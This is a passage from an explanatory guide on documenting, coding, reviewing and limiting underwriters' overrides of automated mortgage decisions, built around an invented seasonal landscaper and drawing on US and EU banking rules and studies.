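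The record should then give the recalculated ratio and an off-season budget, because the ratio doesn't show whether the household can cover its expenses until April. Next, it should list the compensating factors, where an officer can easily count the same money twice. If the budget already uses the landscaper's $6,000 to cover winter expenses, that money can't also count as a reserve.

The record should cite the policy clause that covers the override, so a reviewer can check what the lender allows and who may approve it. It should also name the people who requested and approved the override and give the time of each action. These details show whether the right person approved the exception before the lender committed to the loan. For corporate loans, the Basel Committee requires someone who doesn't directly benefit from the lending to complete or approve the rating. The same rule makes sense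 for household loans, especially where the lender pays officers by volume. Both the requester and the approver should also state whether they know the applicant.

Finally, the record should list any conditions on the loan, such as a second check of the landscaper's savings after closing.

If the officer was influenced by a fact that the lender is not legally allowed to consider, leaving it out of the record only hides the problem, and a colleague should make a new decision on the application.

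### A full record and a poor one

Here are two invented records of the landscaper's exception. In this version, a gift from a parent covers the down payment and closing costs, and the lender has a written exception for seasonal workers.

| Field | Full record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| System's result | 30 June 2026: declined, DTI 55.6%, limit 43% | Declined |
| Version and inputs | Software 8.2, lending policy of 1 June 2026. Income $3,600, debts $2,000 including the new mortgage | |
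| Correction | 1 July: income changed to $4,560 under Fannie Mae's seasonal rule, ($57,600 + $57,600 + $21,600) ÷ 30. New DTI 43.9%. Desktop Underwriter approves; lender's limit still exceeded | |
| Fact the system lacked | Pay stops from December to March each year. The average includes three of this year's four unpaid months but only three of its eight paid ones | Seasonal worker |
| Evidence | W-2s for 2024 and 2025; payslips from the end of June 2025 and June 2026, each showing $21,600 for the year to date; call to employer on 1 July; 12 months of bank statements | |
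| Recalculated DTI | 43.9% under the rule; 41.7% on the last 12 months' pay | |
| Off-season budget | $6,000 now, plus $2,000 a month to November, makes $16,000. Four winter months cost $15,200. $800 left on 31 March | |
| Compensating factors | $6,000 stays in the account after closing. The budget already counts it, and there is no other reserve | Good customer |
| Policy clause | Section 4.3: up to 1 point over the limit for two steady seasons, a 12-month DTI within the limit, and savings to last the winter | |
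| Reason code | SEAS-DATE | Other |
| People and times | Requested by loan officer 114 on 1 July, 15:20. Approved by senior underwriter 27 on 2 July, 10:40. Neither knows the applicant | Approved by officer 114 |
| Conditions | Gift letter on file. Balance after closing at least $6,000 in early July, or $8,000 if closing slips to early August | |

The poor record, "good customer, seasonal worker", may be true, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether the officer corrected the income or accepted a ratio of 55.6 percent. The reviewer also can't check whether the household will have money in February or whether officer 114 had the authority to exceed the limit.

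"Good customer" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the landscaper has always paid on time, which the credit score already reflects. It could also mean that the landscaper keeps a large balance at the bank or knows the officer socially.

The same four words would also fit the ski instructor in a first season and the landscaper with falling pay, whose applications call for different decisions. A reviewer with three identical notes would have to review all three files from the start.

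With the full record, the reviewer can check the housekeeper's application against the conditions in section 4.3 one by one. If the housekeeper's closing money also comes from elsewhere, the lender should have offered the same exception. The full record doesn't prove that approving the landscaper was wise. A reviewer can see the $800 margin and may think it too thin.

### Reason codes

A reason code is a fixed label for the ground of an override, which a lender uses for counting and comparing. FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose chapter on underwriting dates from 2007, describes three common types of override:

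- Informational overrides, in which someone learns a fact that the scoring process doesn't include.
- Policy overrides, in which management has set special rules for certain applications.
- Intuitional overrides, in which someone relies on judgment instead of the model.

These categories are a useful start, and a lender that finds many intuitional overrides should ask why. But they are too broad to use alone, because "informational" would cover the landscaper's winter layoff, the ski resort that hasn't opened, and a neighbour's fifteen years of utility bills.

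Overrides coded "other" make the counts for the specific codes unreliable. Suppose a lender makes 300 overrides in a year, and officers label 180 of them "other" and 40 "seasonal income". The lender can't conclude that it made only 40 overrides for seasonal workers, because any number of the 180 might also have been for seasonal workers. Officers in a hurry will choose "other" because it fits everything, so the lender should make it the slowest option by requiring a written description and a second approver. If the same description keeps coming up, the lender should give it its own code.

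A single code for seasonal income is also too broad. Suppose a lender approves 100 loans under it and 12 default. That is above the 10 percent break-even rate in the earlier example, so the lender might stop making these exceptions. But perhaps 60 of the borrowers had steady pay, and 2 of them defaulted (3.3 percent). The other 40 had falling pay, and 10 of them defaulted (25 percent). With separate codes, the lender could keep making exceptions for borrowers with steady pay while ending them for those with falling pay.

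A lender could split the code like this:

| Code | Ground | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SEAS-DATE | Pay is steady, and the prescribed average is too low only because of the application date | Two W-2s, and payslips from the same month in both years |
| SEAS-WINTER | The borrower has off-season pay that is too recent to count as qualifying income | Payslips or benefit statements from the last off-season |
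| SEAS-SHORT | The borrower is new to this employer but has worked earlier seasons in the same line of work | W-2s from the earlier employers |
| SEAS-DIP | One season was poor for a reason that has ended, such as an illness | Proof of the cause, and payslips since the return to full hours |
| SEAS-RISK | High-side: the system approved, but the next season is in doubt | The employer's statement or a public notice |

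Input corrections belong on a separate list. When two codes fit, the officer should choose the reason without which the lender would have declined, and enter the other as secondary. The lender can test whether the definitions are clear by giving two underwriters the same twenty files and checking how often they choose the same code. A small lender with twelve seasonal exceptions a year will learn little from splitting the codes into ten.

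Staff should not change or remove the exception code after the decision. The FDIC notes that lenders often keep the code even when the condition behind it has gone, and it asks examiners to check whether dropping or changing codes undermines the tracking of exceptions. In the landscaper's case, the prescribed average brings the ratio within the limit by the end of August. An employee might then delete the code as outdated, and the lender would lose track of a loan it approved by exception.

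### What banking rules require

The most explicit legal duty to record overrides applies to banks that use their own risk ratings to calculate their required capital. For model-based ratings, the Basel Committee requires these banks to have guidelines for monitoring cases where people override the rating, exclude variables or alter inputs. The guidelines must identify who is responsible for approving such changes. An underwriter who tells a model to ignore the landscaper's employment gap would be excluding a variable, even without overriding the final rating.

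The Basel standard becomes binding through national or EU law. Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), requires banks to document when human judgment may override the inputs or outputs of a rating, and which staff may approve this. Banks must also document each override and the person responsible, and analyse how the overridden loans perform, including the results for each person who made overrides. The EU's later banking reform, published on EUR-Lex, amended only the first paragraph of Article 172, so these duties remain.

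Article 172(3) covers ratings for both retail and corporate loans, but not lending decisions as such. Suppose an EU bank's model gives the landscaper a 7.6 percent chance of default. If an underwriter changes the rating because of the landscaper's savings, the bank must document the change. But the article doesn't clearly apply if the underwriter keeps the rating and approves a loan above the bank's DTI limit. The bank should document both kinds of override in the same way, so that staff have no reason to choose one because it requires less paperwork.

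In the United States, examiners' handbooks describe similar practices, but the handbooks are not law. The FDIC tells its examiners to look for guidelines and limits on exceptions, and for procedures to track them. According to the OCC, banks typically track overrides by reason, channel, score band and the analyst who approved the credit, so the record needs a field for each. Both handbooks are about credit cards, but this advice doesn't depend on the type of loan.

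### How long to keep it

Regulation B requires a lender to keep the application and the written information used to evaluate it, including any override record, though it does not require the lender to write one. For consumer credit, the lender must keep these records for 25 months after telling the applicant its decision. Regulation Z separately requires mortgage lenders to keep evidence of compliance with the ability-to-repay rule for three years after closing.

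These minimums are too short for the landscaper's record. If the lender announces its decision on 2 July 2026, the 25 months end on 2 August 2028, after only two winters. An applicant can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for up to five years after a violation, in this case until July 2031. The borrower's foreclosure defence under the ability-to-repay rule has no time limit.

It makes sense to keep the record of an approved exception for the life of the loan. Records of declined requests should be kept for at least five years, since an applicant who alleges discrimination will want to compare them with the approvals. The lender also needs to keep the documents that the record cites, such as payslips, because a note describing them proves little on its own.

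### Notices to applicants who are declined

A lender doesn't need to explain an approval to the applicant. But if it still declines the loan after a review, or a person declines a loan the system approved, the lender must send an adverse action notice and follow Regulation B's rule on giving reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score doesn't satisfy that rule.

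Under the official commentary, the reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. Suppose the underwriter refuses the exception because closing would empty the landscaper's account. The application failed the DTI limit and then the review, so the safest notice gives both DTI and insufficient savings as reasons. If it mentioned only DTI, the landscaper might respond by making a larger down payment, which would leave even less money for the winter.

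When an underwriter declines an applicant the automated system approved (a high-side override), the reasons given must be the ones the underwriter actually relied on. For example, an underwriter may decline an applicant because their employer is about to close. The nearest reason on the regulation's sample form is "temporary or irregular employment", but that is wrong for someone with a permanent job. The underwriter should instead choose "other", which requires a description, and write that the employer has announced its closure.

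If the lender offers a smaller loan and the landscaper accepts, the lender need not send an adverse action notice. If the landscaper doesn't accept, the lender has 90 days from the offer to send one, unless the offer already included it. The record should therefore include the offer, its date and the reply.

The CFPB withdrew two circulars on notices for decisions that involve complex models on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Circular 2022-03 covered lenders that use complex algorithms, including AI, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary. The bureau held that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons even if its model is hard to explain. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to rely on the sample form's checklist when the listed reasons don't match the real ones.

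The two were among 67 documents that the bureau withdrew that day while it reviewed its guidance. It said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). Consumer lawyers may still cite the old documents in court, and NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how.

The withdrawal leaves in place lenders' duty to give specific reasons, because that duty is in Regulation B itself. The official commentary also rules out checking the closest reason on the form if it isn't the one the lender used. A lender that tells the landscaper only that "the model declined" still breaks the rule. The underwriter's record makes the notice easier to write because it already contains the real reason.

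### Reasons written afterwards

An officer who writes the reason for an override after the decision can choose whichever reason now looks best. Suppose the landscaper misses the February payment, and in March a manager asks why the lender made an exception. The officer finds the June bank statement and writes that the $6,000 in savings justified it. That may have been the reason at the time, but it's also possible that nobody looked at the statement until March.

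The lender can guard against this by having its software timestamp every entry and document, and by withholding approval until the required fields are complete. An officer who has good reason to add something later, such as a fact they forgot to write down, should add it as a new dated entry and leave the original unchanged. A reviewer can then give the later entry less weight without ignoring it.

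Rationales drafted by AI cause a similar problem, even if the underwriter requests one within a minute of deciding. From the landscaper's file, a language model could justify an approval by writing that two steady seasons and $6,000 in savings outweigh a small excess over the limit, or justify a decline by writing that an $800 margin would not get the household through a short season. Both statements fit the file, so a reader can't tell from either one why the underwriter made the decision. The draft may also include a plausible detail that nobody checked, such as the employer's promise to rehire in April.

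Using AI to draft comments could also make them less informative. At the Chinese lender, long comments were associated with better decisions, probably because officers wrote more when they had learned more. If software writes every comment, they can all be long, and a reviewer will learn nothing from their length.

Software, including AI, can still copy the inputs and version numbers, calculate the ratios and the winter budget, and warn an officer who cites a fact without a supporting document. The officer should write the missing fact and the reason for acting on it before seeing any draft from the software. If AI then edits the text, the lender should label the edited version and keep the officer's original, which is better evidence even if it is clumsily written, because the officer made the decision.

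### Whether the paperwork deters good overrides

A full record takes time to write, and some officers will decline a deserving applicant to avoid it. If it takes 20 minutes at $60 an hour, it costs the lender $20, while the landscaper's loan has an expected gain of more than $1,300 under the earlier assumptions. But the officer may get nothing for the extra work, and where managers count approvals, it leaves less time for the next application.

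Having to write down a reason deters some overrides, which is useful because people who are free to overrule a formula tend to do so too often. An officer unwilling to write down a reason may not have a strong one. But paperwork also deters good overrides when the file has many documents, and a seasonal worker's file has more than a salaried employee's.

Lenders can reduce the paperwork for exceptions that meet written conditions, such as section 4.3 in the sample record. The officer could confirm each condition and attach the evidence, and the software could fill in the rest. A longer explanation is worth the time only when the case falls outside those conditions.

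Requiring a short record when an officer decides against an override also helps. Whenever a mismatch with the W-2 obliges the officer to ask about seasonal work, the officer should note the answer, whether or not the loan goes ahead. Officers then couldn't avoid writing a record by declining the loan, and the housekeeper's file would show whether anyone asked about the winter.

Overrides can fall sharply even if officers haven't become more careful. The FDIC warns that a lack of exceptions can be a sign of risk, because the policy may be too general to set clear limits. Officers may also be correcting inputs instead of recording overrides. If an override takes 20 minutes and an input correction takes two, some will enter the landscaper's income as $4,800 and let the system approve the loan. Corrections therefore need the same evidence as overrides, though less explanation.

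## Reviewing overrides and changing the model

Records of overrides are useful only if someone reviews them. Without a review, a lender is likely to miss its losses first, because they appear late. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin for national banks that the agency has since withdrawn, noted that it can take 18 to 24 months to find out how creditworthy new borrowers are. Suppose a lender makes 20 seasonal exceptions a month, and a fifth of the borrowers will default. If it gains $6,000 on each repaid loan and loses $54,000 on each default, it loses an average of $6,000 per exception. If it takes 18 months to notice, it will have made 360 exceptions, with an expected loss of $2.16 million.

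Favouritism is just as hard to see, because an officer who approves six friends in a year leaves six files that may each look reasonable. The pattern appears only when someone compares that officer's approvals with colleagues' approvals.

Correcting landscapers' incomes by hand every June also doesn't fix the model. It will make the same mistake the following June, and applicants whose officers don't notice will stay declined. US regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk, in a copy posted by the FDIC (2024), described overrides as a sign that a model has limitations or isn't working as intended. It also warned that people are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. Officers paid by loan volume will therefore probably report mostly wrongful declines.

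### Limits on authority and a second approval

A lender can start by limiting who may override and by how much. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), a booklet for bank examiners, describes approval by individuals, committees, or a series of people with increasing authority. Individuals are faster and clearly accountable, while committees share knowledge but can leave nobody responsible.

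The landscaper's lender might let a senior underwriter approve a debt-to-income ratio up to 1 percentage point over the 43 percent limit and a credit manager up to 3 points over, with no approvals beyond that. At a monthly income of $4,560, one point is about $46 a month in debt payments. A loan with several small exceptions should go to a more senior approver than its ratio alone requires, because the OCC's examiners' booklet *Retail Lending* warns that multiple exceptions on one loan generally increase its risk.

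Staff have an incentive to keep loans just under any such limit. If the senior underwriter's authority ends at 44 percent, a reviewer should compare the number of exceptions just below 44 percent with the number just above. Some drop above the limit is natural because those exceptions need a more senior approver. But if many of the loans just below it also have re-entered incomes, staff may be adjusting figures, as loan officers did at the European bank that Berg and colleagues studied.

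The second approval has to come before the lender pays out the money, so that the lender can still refuse the loan. The approver should recalculate the landscaper's income from the payslips and confirm shortly before closing that the $6,000 is still in the account.

Adding an approver can also make both people less careful. If the officer and the approver each independently catch 80 percent of mistakes, 4 percent get through. If each relies on the other and catches only half, 25 percent get through, which is more than the 20 percent that one careful person would miss.

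### Reviewers who approve without looking

After 200 good files, a reviewer expects the next one to be good too. A reviewer who has never refused an exception may work with excellent loan officers or may have stopped reading the files, and the approval rate can't show which.

Timestamps help a little in identifying rushed approvals. Someone who approves 40 exceptions in an hour spends an average of 90 seconds on each, which isn't long enough to check three documents and a winter budget. But a file that stayed open for half an hour may not have been under review the whole time.

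A better test is to include some files with known mistakes, such as a budget that counts the same $6,000 twice. A reviewer who catches only half of such mistakes has about a 3 percent chance of catching five out of five. The lender should tell staff that it uses test files, and block those files from funding. The OCC tells bank examiners to check reviewers in a similar way, by comparing their own findings from a sample of loans with those of the bank's reviewers and finding out why the reviewers missed anything.

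The approver can also work out the ratio and the lowest winter balance before seeing the officer's figures. Otherwise the approver's answer may move towards the officer's, as the radiologists' assessments moved towards the AI's estimates in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Doing this for every loan would be slow, so a lender might do it only for exceptions outside the written grounds and a random tenth of the rest.

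### Sampling and counting

Someone independent of the lending staff should also reread a sample of overrides after the loans close. Suppose this person picks 30 of a year's 300 overrides at random. If 30 of the 300 have a serious defect, the sample has only about a 4 percent chance of containing none of them. If only six have one, the sample will miss them all more than half the time. A random sample of this size will probably catch a common problem but can easily miss a rare one, such as an officer who approves a few friends. To look for rare problems, the reviewer has to pick files deliberately, for example those where one officer both knew the employer and requested the exception.

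The sample should include loans that the lender never recorded as exceptions, such as one that an officer got past the limit by entering $4,800 as the landscaper's income. The OCC calls exceptions that staff failed to identify "unidentified exceptions" and says that a large number of them should prompt a search for the cause.

A count of overrides covers every file, but to turn it into a rate, the lender must first decide what to divide it by. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the system declines 300, and officers approve 30 of those. If the lender also makes all 700 loans that the system approved, the 30 overrides are 10 percent of declines, 4.1 percent of loans made, and 3 percent of applications. The OCC's 1997 bulletin recommended using the share of declines for low-side overrides like these. For high-side overrides, in which officers decline applicants who had passed, it recommended dividing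 by the number of applicants who had passed.

The bulletin also objected to leaving borderline cases out of the override count. Some banks referred applicants who scored between 190 and 210 to an analyst and counted overrides only outside that band. A lender that refers applicants with debt-to-income ratios between 43 and 45 percent to an underwriter could do the same, and its count would then omit the landscaper's approval at 43.9 percent. The approval could also be left out because *Retail Lending* lists debt-to-income exceptions under credit policy and overrides under credit scoring, so a manager who reads only the override report may never see it.

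According to the same booklet, simpler community banks generally track only low-side overrides. That is a mistake even at a small bank, because the count then omits cases where officers unfairly decline applicants the system approved.

Fannie Mae's average puts the landscaper over the limit from April to July, so a lender with many similar applicants will make more exceptions each spring even if its officers behave as before. The lender should therefore compare June's exceptions with those from the previous June. According to the OCC, many managers find two years of quarterly figures most useful for spotting seasonal patterns.

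Comparing officers is harder because luck produces large differences. If 20 officers each handle 50 declines and have the same 10 percent chance of overriding any of them, each should make about five overrides, but there is almost a 40 percent chance that at least one will make ten or more. An unusual rate may also reflect where the officer works, such as a ski town with many seasonal workers, so it is a reason to read that officer's files before drawing a conclusion.

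### Caps on the override rate

A reader asked the trade newsletter Compliance Action (1999) whether examiners really looked for discrimination at lenders with override rates above 10 percent. The newsletter replied that the "word on the street" was that examiners, at least at the OCC, were using a 10 percent guideline, but that it was not in their written procedures. It advised lenders to audit their overrides at 5 percent or even less.

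The OCC's bulletin from that period told banks to set their own maximum rates and didn't mention 10 percent. It said a reasonable rate depended on the product, the purpose of the model, and how far the bank had moved from manual to automated decisions. So 10 percent was at most an informal habit of some examiners in the 1990s, and the newsletter didn't specify the denominator.

A cap is still useful because it limits the damage if the officers are wrong about every exception, or if one bad season hits every borrower at once. In its 2026 booklet, the OCC points out that exceptions can look harmless individually but add significant risk together, even when each has good mitigating facts. Banks therefore often limit exceptions as a share of their loans or capital, and may set a separate limit for one type, such as car loans with debt-to-income exceptions.

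But an override rate below the cap doesn't show that the overrides are good. Suppose two lenders each decline 300 applicants. The first overrides 12 (4 percent), and four of those borrowers default. The second overrides 60 (20 percent), and three default. With the same gains and losses as before, the first lender loses $168,000 on its overrides and the second earns $180,000. The second lender's override rate is twice the informal maximum because its software misreads seasonal pay and its officers keep correcting the results. It should fix the software, because a cap would only stop the officers from correcting the errors.

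A very low override rate is also worth investigating, because officers may be recording overrides as input corrections. A cap on overrides is more useful if exceeding it triggers a review of the reasons, and if the lender can raise the cap after that review.

### What repayment can show

The best evidence about overrides is whether the borrowers repay. The OCC recommends regularly comparing loans with exceptions to loans without them. For seasonal exceptions, the most informative comparison is with loans to seasonal workers just under the limit, because comparing them with all borrowers' loans would mix the effect of the override with the effect of seasonal work.

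Most lenders will have too few cases for a clear answer. Suppose 6 of 60 borrowers with overrides default, which is 10 percent and exactly the break-even rate. A standard 95 percent range for the true rate, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed default rate, n is the number of loans, and z is 1.96. With p = 0.10 and n = 60, the range runs from about 5 to 20 percent. At 5 percent, each override earns the lender $3,000 on average, and at 20 percent each one loses $6,000. The same six defaults are compatible with both.

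| Defaults | Overridden loans | Range for the true default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 4.7% to 20.1% |
| 24 | 240 | 6.8% to 14.4% |
| 60 | 600 | 7.8% to 12.7% |
| 240 | 2,400 | 8.9% to 11.3% |

A lender that makes 60 seasonal exceptions a year would need ten years to reach the 600 loans in the third row, and by then its software, its officers and the economy would all have changed. With 60 loans, the range includes the break-even rate of 10 percent for anything from 2 to 10 defaults. It would take 11 defaults to put the whole range above break-even, and the 60 loans would then have lost $300,000. The lender should therefore watch for earlier signs, such as payments 30 days late in February. If they appear in one type of exception, it should suspend that type while it reads the files.

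When a loan approved by override defaults, reviewers should look at what the officer knew at the time, and do the same for a few that were repaid. If half of the defaulted loans had thin winter budgets, there is little reason to blame those budgets for the defaults if half of the repaid loans had them too.

Repayment records also don't cover the applicants who stayed declined. If the lender declined 600 seasonal workers and overrode 60 of the declines, it has no loan to observe for the other 540. Some of them would have repaid, but those mistaken declines never appear in a report. The lender can't assume that the 540 would have repaid like the 60, because officers may have picked the safest applicants, or only the most persuasive.

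If a lender assigns files to officers at random, it can compare strict and lenient officers to estimate the risk of the additional loans that lenient officers approve. Suppose the strict officers approve 100 of 1,000 declined applicants, and 6 default. The lenient officers approve 300 of another 1,000, and 36 default, a rate of 12 percent. If the lenient officers approve everyone the strict officers would have approved, the 200 additional borrowers account for about 30 of those defaults, and their default rate is about 15 percent. The lenient officers' average can therefore understate the risk of the additional loans.

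The lender could also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally decline. If each has a 12 percent chance of default, 50 such loans would cost about $60,000, which may be small compared with the cost of years of wrong decisions. For mortgages, the lender could sample only from applicants who meet the ability-to-repay rule. Credit bureau records are cheaper and show how declined applicants did on loans from other lenders, but those loans may have had different payments, and some applicants never got a loan.

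### When an override should become a rule

If officers keep overriding for the same reason and the loans do well, the lender should consider changing the policy or the model. The 2011 guidance said a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, often means a model needs revision. *Retail Lending* similarly says that management may revise a policy when loans with a certain exception perform better than expected.

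Software may be able to learn such overrides. In *Managers Versus Machines*, Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) studied a large US bank where a scorecard rated business borrowers from 1 (safest) to 15 and managers could then change the rating. They trained algorithms on 37,449 ratings of 4,414 customers from 2010 to 2018, using company finances and recorded judgments such as how well the borrower's management had responded to past trouble. The best algorithm matched the manager's final rating in just under 96 percent of cases.

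That figure includes the many ratings that managers left unchanged. Among borrowers whom the scorecard rated 9, the most common rating, managers kept 7,671 ratings and moved 4,437 by one or two steps. Always predicting "no change" would have been right for 63 percent of these. The algorithm did far better, so it must have predicted many of the changes too. Its accuracy may be overstated, though, because the average customer appears more than eight times in the data and the researchers treated the ratings as independent. Predicting a rating is easier when the algorithm has been trained on another rating of the same customer than when the applicant is new.

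Harding and Vasconcelos set out to copy the managers' decisions, not to test whether they were right. Only 359 of the loans defaulted, too few for the researchers to judge the ratings. An algorithm that copies overrides will copy the bad ones too. The managers' position also differed from that of a loan officer who wants to approve a landscaper. The bank judged them on the risk they took and kept them separate from the staff who sold loans, and they raised risk ratings more often than they lowered them.

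The study also attributes most of the algorithm's misses to a few managers. At the 5 percent significance level, 14 of the 328 managers were unusually hard to predict. But 328 tests at that level would produce about 16 such results by chance, so a bank shouldn't discipline anyone on this evidence.

What a lender can take from the study is that experienced people's adjustments often follow a pattern. If the pattern is sound, the lender can write it down and apply it to everyone, including applicants whose officers would never have thought of it. How it should do this depends on the reason:

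| Recurring reason | What the lender should change |
|---|---|
| The software divides year-to-date pay by the months elapsed | The calculation, immediately |
| Pay is steady, and the ratio is over the limit only because of the application date | The lender's own limit, which it could apply to the 12-month ratio |
| Savings will last the winter | The model's inputs, after a test on past loans |
| One season was poor for a reason that has ended | Nothing yet, because the reasons differ too much |

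The lender can make the first change without repayment data, because the calculation is wrong whether or not landscapers repay. If the change costs $10,000 and an average good loan is worth $1,440 to the lender, the lender recovers the cost after seven good loans it would otherwise not have made.

The second change works because the lender sets the 43 percent limit. The lender would still report $4,560 and 43.9 percent to Fannie Mae, whose software allows up to 50 percent, but it could apply its own limit to the 12-month figure of 41.7 percent. The landscaper would then pass in any month of the year without an exception.

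Some overrides may be better left to people even when they follow a pattern. Once applicants and brokers know that $6,000 in the bank leads to an approval, some will borrow $6,000 for a month. An officer who reads the statements might notice the sudden deposit, which a check of the closing balance alone would not reveal. A lender that automates an exception also has to automate the checks officers used to make it safe.

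Before switching, the lender should run both the old and new rules on last year's applications. The new rules should change the landscaper's result but not the bookkeeper's. After the switch, the lender should expect a higher default rate among the remaining overrides. In the earlier example of 100 exceptions with 12 defaults, a rule that approved the 60 borrowers with steady pay would leave 40 overrides with a default rate of 25 percent. A manager who didn't know about the change might blame the officers for the increase.

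### Adding bank-account data

Twelve or more months of bank-account data could replace many of the questions an officer has to ask a seasonal worker. The data show when pay stops, when it resumes and how much money is left in between. Using this data to assess a borrower is known as cash-flow underwriting. In *Installment Lending*, the OCC already tells examiners to evaluate whether a bank relies on the inflows and outflows of a customer's deposit accounts.

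The length of the history matters a lot because, in early April, the last three months of statements would show no wages for the landscaper. Twelve months always include one full season's pay and one winter, and 24 months also show whether the gap in wages recurs.

A badly designed model can miscalculate income even with a full year of data. Deposits show take-home pay, which for the landscaper is $46,400 a year, or $3,867 a month. If the software treated that as gross income, the debt-to-income ratio would be 51.7 percent, an error nearly as bad as the original one. The software could also mistake a transfer back from a winter savings account for extra pay, which would lower the ratio.

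The average balance is misleading too. In a normal year that starts with an empty account, the landscaper's month-end balance averages about $8,170. The colleague who earns the same salary in equal payments averages about $430, because nothing builds up for the winter. In a model that used average balances, the landscaper would appear almost 19 times richer, although both have $800 left at the end of March. A better input is the balance at the start of the off-season minus the spending expected before work resumes, which for the landscaper is also $800.

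The evidence for adding such an input is promising but indirect. The JPMorgan Chase Institute's study and Ganong and Noel's both link default to a shortage of cash, but neither tested a model that approves seasonal workers from their bank data. A lender could run a first test itself by taking loans from three years ago, calculating the winter balance from the statements it held then, and checking whether that balance predicts default among borrowers with similar scores and ratios. It would also need to check how the new input affects different groups of applicants, including people who are paid in cash or keep money in several accounts.

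### The April 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026, the three main US banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, also rescinded the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a handbook booklet on model risk. The Federal Reserve published the same text in letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

These documents, now replaced, contained the regulators' plainest statements about overrides of models. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* doesn't use the word "override". It still recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, listening to the people who use the model, and considering changes when results drift, and it notes that good documentation helps a bank track exceptions. But it omits the earlier instruction to analyse the reasons for overrides and the warning about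 a high override rate.

The guidance is also not enforceable. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

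The guidance probably doesn't cover a fixed debt-to-income limit. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, as well as rule-based software with no such theory behind its "design or use". Dividing $2,000 by $4,560 is simple arithmetic, and comparing the result with 43 percent applies a rule.

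The lender's own 43 percent limit probably isn't covered by the guidance, because it is not complex and does not produce an estimate. A model-risk team could object that someone may have chosen 43 percent after a statistical study of defaults, so a theory does underlie the design. That is a fair reading of the second exclusion, but the limit would still have to meet the other two requirements. If the landscaper's application also goes through an underwriting model that weighs the ratio together with credit history to predict default, the guidance clearly covers that model.

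This makes less difference than it seems, because bank examiners also review exceptions to lending policy. According to the OCC's *Credit Risk* (2026), the agency issued its booklet on lending in June 2026. The booklet specifically lists debt-to-income exceptions and covers how exceptions are approved, limited in number, tracked, and compared with other loans. It is now a more useful guide to the landscaper's exception than the guidance on models.

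The new guidance covers conventional AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore gives no standards for a lender that lets an AI agent recommend overrides, although it says that the bank's own risk management should still cover such tools. The OCC (2026) has since published a separate framework for examiners on what it calls "Super Intelligence", which includes AI in credit decisions and has sections on human control and performance monitoring. State examiners may matter more for smaller lenders. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions that examiners may ask about AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).
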